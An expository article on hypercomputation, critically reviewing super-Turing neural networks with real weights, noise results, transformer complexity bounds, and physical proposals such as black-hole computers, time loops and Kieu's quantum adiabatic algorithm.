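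Penrose might reply that he was writing about understanding, and some mathematicians' comments on the 166-page manuscript seem to support him. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. But Maynard was describing what readers get out of the proof, not whether the system that wrote it understood anything. Readers can have the same difficulty with a badly written human proof.

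No finite list of theorems could settle whether mathematicians are machines. A program can store any finite set of correct answers, so everything mathematicians have proved is compatible with their being machines. But building a machine that produced all the same theorems would not prove that they are.

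## Neural networks with infinitely precise weights

A neural network could gain in a finite time extra power similar to that of a machine that takes infinitely many steps, if one of its weights had infinitely many digits and those digits held the right answers. In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, then both at Rutgers University, worked out exactly how much such a network could compute. Siegelmann also coined the term "super-Turing", which, according to Dodig Crnkovic and Giovagnoli's *Computing Nature* (2012), usually implies that somebody could build the machine.

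### Whole-number, rational and real weights

The connections of a recurrent network form loops, so its state at one moment affects its state at the next. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, study recurrent networks with a fixed number of neurons. Each neuron holds a number x_i between 0 and 1, and all the neurons update together by the rule

x_i(t + 1) = σ(Σ_j a_ij x_j(t) + Σ_j b_ij u_j(t) + c_i).

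The inputs u_j arrive one bit at a time, and the weights a_ij, b_ij and c_i never change. The function σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, and turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. Inputs and outputs are finite strings of 0s and 1s, so only the values inside the network are continuous.

If all the weights are whole numbers and every neuron starts at 0, each sum is a whole number and σ turns it into 0 or 1. A network of N neurons then has at most 2^N states, so it is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Such a network can check whether a string has an even number of 1s. No such network can check whether a string has as many 0s as 1s for strings of every length, because the difference between the two counts can exceed the number of states.

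Rational weights allow a single neuron to hold an unlimited amount of memory. The network can store a stack of bits as a number q written in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 bit and the digit 3 for each 1 bit, so the stack 1, 0, 0 becomes 0.311. It puts a new bit b on top by replacing q with q/4 + (2b + 1)/4. It reads the top bit by computing σ(4q − 2), and removes it by subtracting the top digit from 4q. Two stacks can represent a Turing machine's tape, one for the squares to the left of the head and one for the rest. Siegelmann (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, showed that rational networks can simulate every Turing machine in linear time, and that about 1,000 neurons are enough for a universal one. A Turing machine can also do arithmetic with fractions, so rational networks are no stronger than Turing machines.

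Real weights change this.

| Weights | Problems the network can solve in any amount of time | Problems it can solve in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | Those a finite automaton can solve | The same |
| Rational numbers | Those a Turing machine can solve | P |
| Real numbers | Every yes-or-no problem about finite strings | P/poly, a larger class than P |

A neural network with just one irrational weight can compute things that no Turing machine can, but only if that weight is an uncomputable number. An ordinary program can print the digits of √2, so a Turing machine can compute anything that a network whose only irrational weight is √2 can.

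### An answer table in one number

To see how an uncomputable weight could help, number all programs that take no input. Let d_n be 3 if program n halts and 1 if it runs forever, and let

w = d_1/4 + d_2/4² + d_3/4³ + ...

Suppose program 1 halts, programs 2 and 3 run forever, and program 4 halts. Then w begins 0.3113 in base 4, and those four digits contribute about 0.8398 to it.

The network can read this table the same way it reads a stack. The first digit is 3, so w is more than 3/4 and σ(4w − 2) is 1, which means that program 1 halts. The network then multiplies w by 4 and subtracts 3. Leaving out the later digits, this gives 4 × 0.8398 − 3 = 0.3594, or 0.113 in base 4, which is the old table without its first entry. 4 × 0.3594 − 2 is negative, so σ gives 0, which means that program 2 runs forever. To determine whether program n halts, the network removes n − 1 digits and reads the next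 one.

The digits 0 and 2 never occur in w, so a table that starts with a 1 is a number between 1/3 and 1/2, while one that starts with a 3 is between 5/6 and 1. The network therefore never has to separate two nearly equal numbers to read the next digit. Siegelmann and Sontag's own construction uses base 9 and the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, because each entry in their table describes a circuit rather than giving a yes-or-no answer. There is one circuit for each input length, built from "and", "or" and "not" gates, and it solves the problem for inputs of that length. One part of the network, with 16 neurons, finds the right circuit in the table, and another part, with fewer than 1,000, computes the circuit's output.

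### Polynomial-size advice

Complexity theorists already had a model of this sort of help, the Turing machine with advice, which receives an extra string along with its input. The advice may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself, and it need not be computable. P/poly is the class of problems that such a machine can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length.

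Siegelmann (1995), in *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit*, gives the unary halting problem as an example of an uncomputable problem in P/poly. In a simple version, the input is a row of n 1s and the question is whether program n halts. There is only one input of each length, so one bit of advice per length answers it.

Siegelmann and Sontag proved that real-weight networks running in polynomial time solve exactly the problems in P/poly. They use their table of circuits to show that the networks can solve all of these problems. To show that the networks can't solve any others, they prove that an error in a weight grows by at most a constant factor at each step. A run of T steps therefore gives the same output if we cut off every weight after some fixed multiple of T bits. The shortened weights can serve as advice, and a circuit with about T³ gates can do the arithmetic.

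These networks can quickly solve a version of the halting problem, but they probably can't quickly solve every problem in NP. A polynomial amount of advice is too short to list an answer for each of the 2^n inputs of length n. If the networks could quickly solve every problem in NP, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of classes built on top of NP, would collapse to its second level, which few complexity theorists expect.

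Given exponential time, a network can reach the entry for any input, so it can also solve the ordinary halting problem. But a 100-bit program would be around number 10^30 in the list, and the network would need about that many steps to reach its entry. Siegelmann and Sontag prove that most yes-or-no problems take their networks exponential time.

### How precise the weight has to be

Each time the network removes a digit, it multiplies any error in w by 4. For the network to read digit 100 correctly, w must be accurate to within about 4^-100, or 6 × 10^-61. The best optical clocks, among the most precise instruments ever built, are accurate to about one part in 10^18. The same precision in w would give 30 digits, enough to answer the halting question for 30 programs. If w were the length of a rod in metres, changing digit 17 from a 1 to a 3 would lengthen the rod by about the width of an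 atom.

Siegelmann answers that nobody needs infinite precision, because a run of q steps depends on only about the first q bits. That is correct, but the 100th digit of a weight is still just as hard to measure. Her answer also weakens the claim that such a machine would exceed a Turing machine in practice, because an ordinary computer with the same q bits in a file would give the same answers for q steps. Any finite record of the network's behavior is therefore also consistent with rational weights.

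Siegelmann nevertheless suggested in a 1995 article that an idealised physical system could perform this kind of computation. A particle bounces among a finite number of mirrors, and its coordinates as it crosses an imaginary plane encode the machine's tape. The shape of the first mirror encodes the advice for inputs of every length. The proposal assumes that the environment has no noise, that matter is continuous at every scale, and that the first mirror can be made.

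### Where the answers come from

Martin Davis, who had studied under both Emil Post and Alonzo Church (De Mol, Matiyasevich et al., 2025, *Martin Davis*), thought the networks' extra power was no surprise. In *Precision and Turing-computability*, Davis (2002) points out that a network's output is a computable function of its weights. A real number can encode any set of whole numbers, so a network with arbitrary real weights can recognise any set of strings. Davis adds that the weights are in effect inputs, and that getting arbitrary outputs from arbitrary inputs is "not an astounding feat".

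In the same online discussion, José Félix Costa (2002) disagreed, replying that the inputs to these networks are finite and ordinary. He was interested in the exact match between polynomial-time networks and P/poly, not in the fact that the networks can recognise every language. He also said that he wasn't claiming anyone could build one.

Costa is right that the match with P/poly is a substantial theorem, and Davis's remark doesn't explain it. But Davis is right that the power comes from the weights. In *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997) proved that the networks form a hierarchy, with more power as the weights contain more information, taking into account the time needed to construct the weights.

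Another defence, from Siegelmann and Sontag, is that their weights stand for physical quantities such as electrical resistance or the stiffness of a spring, whose exact values may be uncomputable. This is plausible if such quantities really have infinitely many digits, since almost all real numbers are uncomputable. But if the digits of a spring's stiffness are like the results of coin tosses, they are useless as well as uncomputable, because nobody knows of a question that they answer. To make a spring whose stiffness encodes the halting problem, a manufacturer would first have to solve the halting problem.

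It would also be hard to tell whether a given spring was the right one. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Davis argues that no finite amount of data can distinguish a computable sequence from an uncomputable one. A purchaser could run the programs to check the entries for those that halt, but could check only some of the entries for those that don't, and could never finish checking the table.

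Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014) proposed a way to do without real-valued weights. They let the weights change during the run and proved that these networks reach the same super-Turing power even if each changing weight only switches between two values. The proof puts no restriction on how the changes are chosen, however. The sequence of changes can therefore carry an uncomputable table one bit at a time, as the digits of w did. If an ordinary program chooses the changes, a Turing machine can run that program together with the network, and the extra power disappears. (Training is an ordinary program of this kind, apart from the data it uses.)

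### Noise

In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that noise removes the extra power. They assumed that a small random disturbance, with its possible sizes spread smoothly over some range, affects the neurons' values at every step, and that the network must still answer correctly with a probability clearly above one half. Such a network can solve only problems that a finite automaton can solve. The disturbance blurs neighbouring states together, so the network can reliably distinguish only finitely many groups of states. The result also applies to networks with rational weights, because a neuron that holds a stack of 100 bits needs about as much precision as the table needs for its 100th digit.

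The following year, Maass and Sontag proved a stronger result for noise that is usually small but can be any size, such as Gaussian noise. Under such noise, a network can reliably compute an answer only if that answer depends on just a fixed number of symbols at the end of the input. It therefore can't reliably detect whether a string began with a 1 if the string can be any length.

Noisy hardware can still compute useful things. Transistors are noisy, yet a laptop can store a bit for years. The theorems are about a machine of fixed size with inputs of every length, and over an unlimited run even a very rare error eventually happens. Digital circuits make errors rare by pushing every signal back towards 0 or 1 at each step. A real-weight network can't do this, because the correction would erase the small differences that encode its answers.

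Siegelmann responds by using randomness. *Super-Turing Computation* describes her network with simple rational weights and a coin that comes up 1 with probability p, where p may be any real number between 0 and 1. The neurons receive only the 0s and 1s, but the network can estimate p by tossing the coin many times and counting the 1s. This gives it more power than a Turing machine, though less than P/poly.

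This gets around the noise theorems because the randomness is confined to the coin and the neurons compute exactly. It is slow, however, because estimating p within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. A million tosses give about three decimal places, and reading digit 100 of the base-4 table would take about 10^120 tosses. Davis's objection also still applies, because p must already contain the answers. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that a Turing machine with a coin of computable bias, such as a fair coin, can't reliably compute any function that an ordinary Turing machine can't.

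### The time a measurement takes

Costa later studied Turing machines that consult a physical experiment as their oracle, working with Edwin Beggs and John Tucker. Unlike an ideal oracle, an experiment takes time, and in the experiments they analysed that time grows exponentially with the number of digits measured.

An ideal balance with an unknown mass in one pan and a known mass in the other tips toward the heavier side. Its acceleration is proportional to the difference in mass, so the time it takes to move a visible distance is inversely proportional to the square root of that difference. Each further base-4 digit of the unknown mass requires detecting a difference one quarter as large, which doubles the time. If a difference of 1/4 takes one second to detect, a difference of 4^-100 takes 2^99 seconds, or about 2 × 10^22 years, even without friction.

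Beggs, Costa and Tucker conjecture that every reasonable experiment of this sort takes time at least exponential in the number of digits it measures. If they are right, a machine that runs for polynomial time can obtain only a logarithmic number of digits. Running the balance experiment a thousand times longer adds only about 10 digits.

This greatly reduces the machine's power, but the machine can still do more than a Turing machine because advice of logarithmic length can be uncomputable. For example, digit k could give the answer to one halting question, which the machine would use for all inputs between 2^k and 2^(k+1) bits long. The argument from measurement time therefore shows that an uncomputable constant would be of little use, but ruling out any use requires the noise theorems or some physical limit on precision.

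### An optical network

Younger, Redd and colleagues (2017) report in *A Physical Machine Based on a Super-Turing Computational Model* that they built a network that does what no digital computer can. It uses up to 60 laser beams as neurons. An array of tiny mirrors sets each weight by reflecting part of a beam, and a row of light detectors adds up the reflected light. This addition is analog, but a conventional computer applies the squashing function and feeds the signals back into the network.

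Younger and colleagues trained an optical neural network to imitate the logistic map, x → 3.99x(1 − x), whose values are chaotic and never settle into a cycle. For comparison, they trained two digital networks of the same shape, rounding one's output to 9 bits and the other's to 18. Each network fed its output back into its input 20,000 times. The 9-bit network ended up repeating every 22 steps and the 18-bit network every 109 steps, while the optical network showed no repetition. Its nearby states also moved apart at an estimated rate of 1.083 per step, and a positive rate is a sign of chaos. The optical network was precise to only 7 to 8 bits, less than either digital network, so the team concluded that its behaviour was beyond digital computers.

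A machine with finite memory and fixed rules must eventually repeat itself, but noise is enough to explain why the optical network didn't. The 9-bit network would also stop repeating if it were connected to a noise source. Younger and colleagues exclude true random-number generators from their definition of a digital computer, so a cheap random-number chip would also count as super-Turing by their test.

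The task didn't need anything unusual either. An ordinary double-precision program produced the training data, and its output would take more than a million steps to repeat. The data passed the same test for chaos, with a rate of 0.624. The optical network's higher rate means that it didn't reproduce the map very accurately. A Turing machine with unlimited tape can do better than either, since it can calculate the map's values exactly from a rational starting point.

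Younger and colleagues acknowledge that no test can prove a system is chaotic, only that it is compatible with chaos. They also argue that the probabilities in their device are real numbers and so could supply the uncomputable bias that Siegelmann's theory requires. But 20,000 noisy values can't show that a bias is uncomputable, and nobody has suggested which uncomputable problem the device would solve.

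### Analog computers with ordinary constants

Most analog computers were not designed to contain an uncomputable constant. In 1941 Claude Shannon gave a mathematical model of the differential analyser, a machine that solved equations with rotating shafts and wheels. The model's units add, multiply and integrate continuously changing quantities. Modern versions describe the whole machine by differential equations with polynomial right-hand sides.

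Measuring such a machine's computation by its running time permits a version of the Zeno trick. We can change the equations so that the quantities change faster and faster, which fits a long run into a short time. Olivier Bournez, Daniel Graça and Amaury Pouly avoided this by measuring the length of the curve that the solution traces out. Speeding up a run doesn't shorten the curve, and letting the quantities grow enormous lengthens it. They proved in 2016 that if the constants are rational, the yes-or-no problems these machines solve with curves of polynomial length are exactly those in P.

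Digital computation with real numbers gives a similar result. In *Algorithmic Cost in Exact Real Computation*, Hyun, Thies and Ziegler (2026) study a programming language in which real numbers seem to be exact, while the software works out how many digits each intermediate step needs to make the final answer accurate enough. When their measure of cost includes those digits, the functions that programs compute at polynomial cost are the same as those that Turing machines compute in polynomial time. Testing whether a number is positive or negative has infinite cost if the number equals zero, because no finite number of digits can settle the question.

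Continuous quantities don't take a machine beyond Turing's limit, or even beyond P, if its constants are ordinary and we count the resources its precision requires. Analog chips may still save a great deal of time and energy.

### A single pass through a transformer

The networks behind current AI systems store each weight in a small number of bits, often 16 or fewer. A 16-bit weight has 65,536 possible values, enough for eight answers in the base-4 scheme. A model with 10^11 such weights holds 200 gigabytes. One can think of this very large table as a kind of advice, but it is finite and an ordinary computation produced it from data.

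Finite precision isn't always a serious limitation. Maass (1997), in *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets*, studied networks of fixed depth without loops. He showed that, when inputs and outputs are made of bits, somewhat larger networks that use only the weights −1, 0 and 1 can replace many networks with arbitrary real weights. The neurons in the larger networks are threshold gates, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set level and 0 otherwise.

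Circuits with threshold gates also describe what a transformer can do in one pass, when it produces one token from the text so far. TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits of "and", "or", "not" and threshold gates whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially. Adding, multiplying and sorting numbers are all in TC0. In the uniform version of the class, one simple program must write out the circuit for every input length. Without that condition, the circuits could contain an uncomputable table, as the circuits for P/poly can.

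William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that every problem a transformer solves in a single pass is in uniform TC0, if the number of layers is fixed and the precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. Attention mostly multiplies, adds and divides numbers, which shallow threshold circuits can do even for long lists. A fixed number of circuit layers can therefore simulate a fixed number of transformer layers.

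This probably rules out some simple tasks. Suppose a text lists a long series of swaps among five cups and asks for their final order. A person can solve this by updating the order after each swap, but a transformer's number of layers doesn't grow with the list. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, the next class usually studied, then no transformer of this kind can do the task in one pass for lists of every length. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller, but nobody has proved it, or even proved that TC0 differs from P. A transformer can also handle every list up to some fixed length, so the result doesn't predict at what length a particular model will fail.

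### Letting a transformer write out its steps

A model that writes out its reasoning can use many passes. Each pass adds a token to the text, and the next pass reads the longer text, so the text works rather like a tape. For the cups, the model could write down the new order after each swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that transformers with a polynomial number of these passes can solve exactly the problems in P, under certain assumptions about how the layers process their numbers.

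Their 2025 results separate the effect of extra space from that of extra depth. Adding a polynomial number of blank tokens lets a transformer do more work in parallel. An idealised transformer with this padding can solve every problem in uniform TC0, but none outside it. Repeating the same layers helps more. If the number of repetitions grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can solve the cups problem for lists of every length and decide whether two points in a network are connected.

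None of these additions makes an uncomputable problem solvable. Liu, Andoni and Hsu note in *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) that a Turing machine can simulate any transformer by running a Python interpreter on the model's file. If the model picks its tokens at random, the Turing machine needs a source of randomness too, but the 1956 theorem shows that randomness doesn't let either of them compute anything new.

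Liu and colleagues' main result is a transformer counterpart of the universal Turing machine. They fix all the internal weights of a transformer and change only its embedding, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. With a suitable embedding, the fixed transformer exactly reproduces any other transformer with the same number of layers and attention heads (the parts of a layer that compute attention). They prove this for attention-only transformers, which lack the small networks between layers. The lists have to be longer than in the transformer being reproduced, by a factor that grows roughly like H^L for H heads and L layers. With 8 heads and 4 layers, H^L is 4,096.

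Internal weights chosen at random also work, with probability 1. In the theorem, these weights are real numbers with infinitely many digits, so almost every choice is uncomputable. The right embedding compensates for them exactly, so the transformer produces the same output as the ordinary transformer it copies. A transformer with uncomputable weights can therefore still have computable behaviour.

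In practice, a transformer has less memory than these theorems allow. If it can read at most a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the text holds about 17 million bits. If the model always chooses the most likely next token, it will either halt or begin repeating itself within about 2^(17 million) steps, like any other deterministic machine with that much memory. Letting it write to files adds memory and brings it closer to a Turing machine.

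## Whether physics allows a hypercomputer

A network with an uncomputable weight needs somebody to supply the answers in advance. Most other proposals for a hypercomputer use unusual physics to give an ordinary computer endless running time or a result from its own future.

### A computer orbiting a black hole

In relativity, the time a clock measures between two events, called its proper time, depends on the path it takes from one to the other. A spacetime is Malament–Hogarth, after David Malament and Mark Hogarth, if some path of infinite proper time lies entirely in the past of a single event. An observer who reaches that event after a finite proper time could have received a signal from any point on the infinite path.

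This would let an observer find out whether a program p halts. A computer on the endless path simulates p and sends one signal if p halts, while the observer travels to the special event. If the signal has arrived by then, p halts; otherwise, p runs forever. Unlike an accelerating machine, the computer runs at its usual speed by its own clock.

Gábor Etesi and István Németi proposed using a rotating black hole in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times* (2002). A computer orbits the black hole while an observer falls through the outer horizon, the surface from which nothing returns, toward a second horizon further in. The fall takes a finite time by the observer's clock, perhaps a short one, but the computer's whole infinite future lies in the past of an event on the inner horizon. In one of their examples, the computer derives theorems from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics,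 and signals if it finds a contradiction. An observer who reaches the inner horizon without receiving a signal knows that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC can't prove if it is consistent.

The black hole has to rotate or carry charge. Inside one that does neither, the observer inevitably reaches a point where tidal forces, the differences in gravity across a body, tear everything apart. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) reports that tidal forces are negligible for slowly rotating black holes, and that astronomers have evidence of some roughly the size of the solar system.

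Even if the scheme works, the programmer can't send the answer to anyone outside the black hole. As *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) explains, she must cross the outer horizon to have the entire computation in her past.

The computer also has to keep working forever. If it breaks down after a billion years and p would have halted later, the observer receives no signal and wrongly concludes that p never halts. A program that runs forever may also need ever more memory. *Closed Timelike Curves in Relativistic Computation* (2011), which calls relativistic hypercomputation "an infinitely expensive project", describes a Malament–Hogarth spacetime without enough room for that memory, so an endless path alone is not sufficient.

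The inner horizon may be deadly too. Light from the black hole's entire future would reach the observer there in a finite time, and its frequency and energy would increase without limit. Calculations suggest that even slight disturbances make the geometry there break down. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) describes a large class of Malament–Hogarth spacetimes in which an infinite region of space is visible from one event. One version of Roger Penrose's strong cosmic censorship conjecture holds that every realistic spacetime is globally hyperbolic, meaning roughly that the state of the universe at one moment determines everything that happens in it. No Malament–Hogarth spacetime has this property, so that version would rule out the scheme, but it remains unproved.

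### A limit on speeding up a computer

The black-hole scheme is based on general relativity without quantum mechanics. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) adds quantum effects to this and several similar schemes, and finds that these effects prevent an infinite speed-up in each. It defines the time advantage α as the computer's proper time divided by the observer's. If the computer runs for 100 years while the observer ages one year, α is 100.

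The simplest case is flat spacetime, where gravity plays no part. An observer who coasts at a constant velocity gains nothing, because a moving computer appears to run slow. To age less than the computer, the observer has to accelerate while the computer coasts, and then meet it again. This is the familiar twin paradox, in which the travelling twin comes home younger. If the observer accelerates at a constant rate a for a proper time τ, their formula for the time advantage simplifies to

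α = sinh(aτ/2c) / (aτ/2c),

where c is the speed of light and sinh x is (e^x − e^−x)/2. At an acceleration equal to gravity on Earth, ten years for the observer give the computer about 169 years, so α is about 17.

Classically, greater acceleration makes α as large as anyone likes. But quantum field theory predicts that an accelerating observer in empty space detects warm radiation, with a temperature proportional to the acceleration. This is the Unruh effect. At Earth's gravity the temperature is only about 4 × 10^-20 K, but an observer who can't survive temperatures above T can't accelerate faster than the rate that produces T. Borsten and Kim therefore derive

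ln α ≤ πTτ.

This is in units where the speed of light, Planck's constant ħ and Boltzmann's constant k all equal 1. In ordinary units the right-hand side is πkTτ/ħ. The logarithm is the number of e-folds, each of which multiplies the time advantage by e, about 2.7.

For an observer who can survive 300 K, roughly room temperature, the bound allows about 1.2 × 10^14 e-folds a second. This corresponds to an acceleration of about 7 × 10^22 metres per second squared, more than 10^21 times Earth's gravity. A brute-force test of whether a 300-bit machine halts could take a supercomputer 6 × 10^64 years, but an observer at this acceleration would wait only 1.6 trillionths of a second.

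Nothing could make that trip, because in the computer's frame the observer would have to start and finish with a kinetic energy more than 10^86 times its rest energy. Even for a single proton, that is more energy than all the ordinary matter in the observable universe contains. Limits on fuel and the strength of materials would stop any real traveller long before Unruh radiation became a problem.

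The bound does rule out an infinite speed-up, because α is finite at any finite temperature and after any finite wait. No finite speed-up solves the halting problem, because some programs that halt will always take longer than the speed-up allows for.

### Curved spacetimes

Borsten and Kim also check whether several other spacetimes avoid the flat-space bound. In de Sitter space, which expands at a constant rate, the speed-up approaches a fixed factor as the observer waits longer. In a universe that closes up on itself like a cylinder, the observer can travel all the way round and meet the computer again without accelerating, so there is no Unruh radiation. But a closed space changes the energy of the vacuum (the Casimir effect). This energy becomes more concentrated for the observer as its speed approaches that of light, which limits the speed-up.

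Anti-de Sitter space, a solution of Einstein's equations with a negative cosmological constant, is Malament–Hogarth. There the computer accelerates towards the edge of space for an infinite proper time while the observer waits for a finite one. The computer experiences a constant temperature T, which may be low. At any temperature above zero, it has a tiny chance of meeting a particle energetic enough to destroy it, and over an infinite time it almost certainly will. If it can survive collisions up to energy E, the logarithm of its expected lifetime is about E/T. This limits the e-folds per unit of the observer's time to at most about 4E, similar to the flat-space limit.

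A black hole evaporates by emitting Hawking radiation, so it won't last long enough for an infinite computation. A black hole might stop evaporating if it carries a charge it can't lose, but several "swampland" conjectures, which are proposed conditions on any theory of quantum gravity, rule this out. Surrounding the black hole with radiation at its own temperature could also preserve it, but the computer would then sit in that radiation and, as in anti-de Sitter space, eventually meet a particle that destroys it.

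Radiation from a black hole might take a very long time to destroy a computer. A slowly rotating black hole with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-8 K. A computer that can withstand particles of one electronvolt, less than the energy of a photon of visible light, would have an expected lifetime whose logarithm is about 2 × 10^11. That is long enough for almost any finite computation anyone could describe, but not for an infinite one.

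The rate of speed-up in a single dive isn't bounded, because a fast enough observer can reach the inner horizon in an arbitrarily short proper time. To keep the average within their bound, Borsten and Kim rely on the no-transmission principle of Netta Engelhardt and Gary Horowitz. According to this proposed principle of quantum gravity, nobody can pass through the inner horizon, so an observer burns up there and can make the dive only once.

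These results assume that the observer and the computer are large physical objects with finite mass, described by ordinary effective field theory (an approximation that works below some energy). Borsten and Kim exclude an observer made purely of information, who could be scanned, transmitted at the speed of light and rebuilt later. Such an observer would experience no time during a journey of any finite length, but the computer would still take only finitely many steps before the observer returned. The flat-space result is a short calculation from standard physics. The black-hole case is less secure because it rests on conjectures about quantum gravity. Nobody has shown that the bound holds in every possible spacetime.

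### A limit on memory

There is a similar limit on how much memory fits in a given space. Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981 that a system of diameter D and energy E can have only a finite number N of distinguishable states. In the units used above, Borsten and Kim write his bound as

ln N ≤ πED.

They point out that this closely resembles the limit on time, with N in place of the time advantage, the diameter in place of the observer's wait, and energy in place of temperature. A one-kilogram computer 30 centimetres across could store at most about 4 × 10^42 bits, even if it turned all its mass into memory. That is about 10^31 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop.

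Borsten and Kim also consider two ways a computer might get around the limit. It might encode data in a huge number of different kinds of particle, or in the precise value of a field that takes almost no energy to change. Swampland conjectures limit the number of kinds of particle and how far the field can change. They don't limit how finely a computer can read the field, so Borsten and Kim propose a further bound for that.

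If Bekenstein's bound holds, a machine of limited size and energy has finitely many states, like the 300-bit machine. Endless time would then not be enough for a hypercomputer that has to simulate every program, because any fixed amount of memory is too small for some programs.

### Time loops

A closed timelike curve is a path through spacetime that returns to its own past. Some solutions of general relativity contain such curves, but nobody knows whether any exist. A computer that could send data around a closed timelike curve could exploit the fact that its history must be consistent.

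David Deutsch proposed that whatever travels round a time loop must have a probability distribution that the loop leaves unchanged, called a fixed point. Suppose somebody goes back in time and prevents her own birth. She is born if and only if she isn't, which is a contradiction. But if she is born with probability one half, she prevents her birth with probability one half, so the probabilities agree.

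In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson describes how such a loop could solve a search problem with a single test. Suppose we want to find a number, among 2^300 candidates, that passes some test. A number x comes out of the loop, and a program tests it. If x passes, the program sends x back unchanged. If x fails, the program sends back the next number, returning to the first after the last. When some number passes, only passing numbers can have a positive probability at a fixed point, because the steps from any failing number eventually lead to a passing one, which then stays unchanged. When no number passes, all of them are equally likely, so whichever one comes out fails the test, and that failure shows that no number passes.

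Aaronson and Watrous proved in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (2008) that if a closed timelike curve carries only a polynomial amount of data, a polynomial-time computer with access to the loop can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Quantum computers have no advantage over conventional ones here, because an ordinary computer can find the fixed point of a classical or quantum loop using polynomial memory. The machine would be remarkable but not a hypercomputer, since a Turing machine can solve every problem in PSPACE given enough time.

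A loop of unlimited size would be a hypercomputer, because we could use it to find out whether any program p ever halts. Suppose the loop carries a whole number t, which stands for a stage in the run of p. If p has halted by stage t, the computer sends t back unchanged. Otherwise it tosses a fair coin and sends back t + 1 for heads or 0 for tails. If p never halts, the only fixed point gives stage 0 a probability of 1/2, stage 1 a probability of 1/4, stage 2 a probability of 1/8, and so on. If p halts at stage 1,000, every fixed point puts all the probability on stages from 1,000 onwards, because the computer sends those back unchanged and every earlier stage eventually leads to 1,000. We then read the number t that comes out and run p for t steps, which settles the question because a program that ever halts will have done so by then.

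*Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini, 2016) uses fixed points of this geometric kind to prove that computers with unlimited loops can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine with a halting oracle can. The coin is necessary because, without it, a program that never halts would send t to t + 1 forever, and no probability distribution over the whole numbers stays unchanged when every number increases by one.

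The result also depends on Deutsch's rule. Seth Lloyd and colleagues suggested a different rule, which in effect discards every inconsistent history and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Under this rule, polynomial-size loops solve the class of problems called PP, which most complexity theorists believe is smaller than PSPACE but larger than NP. Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini showed that loops of unlimited size solve only computable problems under the same rule if a certain finiteness condition holds. So even if somebody discovered a time loop, we couldn't tell whether it could serve as a hypercomputer without knowing how it resolves paradoxes and whether it could carry unlimited data.

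Aaronson also finds it puzzling that, in the search example, the right number comes out of the loop although no computer ever did the work of finding it. This isn't a contradiction, so it can't prove that such loops don't exist, though some people may take it as a reason to doubt that they do.

### Kieu's quantum algorithm

The physicist Tien Kieu claimed that a quantum system could solve an uncomputable problem without any unusual spacetime. The problem, Hilbert's tenth, is to find one method that decides whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no Turing machine can decide this for every such equation. The problem is as hard as the halting problem.

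Kieu's method, which *Quantum adiabatic algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem* describes, represents each unknown by a number of particles. For the equation D(x, y) = 0, he designs a system in which the state with x particles of one kind and y of another has energy D(x, y)^2. If the equation has a solution, the lowest possible energy is 0, and if not, it is at least 1. The system starts in the lowest-energy state of a simpler set-up. Over a total time T, the experimenter gradually replaces the simple set-up with the one that encodes the equation, so at time t the energy operator is

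H = (1 − t/T) H_start + (t/T) H_equation.

The adiabatic theorem of quantum mechanics guarantees that if the change is slow enough, the system is very likely to end up in its lowest-energy state. The experimenter then counts the particles and puts the numbers into the equation. The equation has a solution if those numbers solve it and no solution otherwise.

It is hard to know when the change is slow enough. This depends on the smallest gap between the lowest energy and the next during the run, which the experimenter doesn't know in advance. If the change is too fast, the system may finish in a higher state, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that no solution exists. Kieu therefore proposed, roughly, making the change slower and slower until some final state has a probability above one half, and taking that state to be the one with the lowest energy.

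Warren Smith refuted this step in *Three counterexamples refuting Kieu's plan for "quantum adiabatic hypercomputation"* (2006) by finding systems in which the wrong state passes the test. Kieu replied in *On the identification of the ground state based on occupation probabilities*, which calls the counterexamples "apparent". He answered a separate critique by Andrew Hodges in *Reply to Andrew Hodges*. In *Hypercomputability of quantum adiabatic processes*, Kieu also stresses that his algorithm may give a wrong answer, with a small probability chosen beforehand.

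Allowing for error doesn't solve the method's problem. If a Turing machine could calculate the probabilities of the final states to any accuracy, it could simulate Kieu's procedure without any particles, and so solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve. So either the probabilities are uncomputable or the test sometimes fails. Kieu maintains that the known impossibility proofs don't apply to his algorithm, but he hasn't convinced his critics that the test works for systems with infinitely many states, as the algorithm requires.

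The number of particles Kieu's system needs is also a physical problem. The smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 with y above zero has x equal to 1,766,319,049, so even this short equation would need nearly two billion particles. In general, no computable formula gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest solution. If one did, a program could try every number up to that limit and decide whether the equation has a solution. The number of particles therefore grows beyond every computable limit, and energy is likely to run out long before the method produces a new result.

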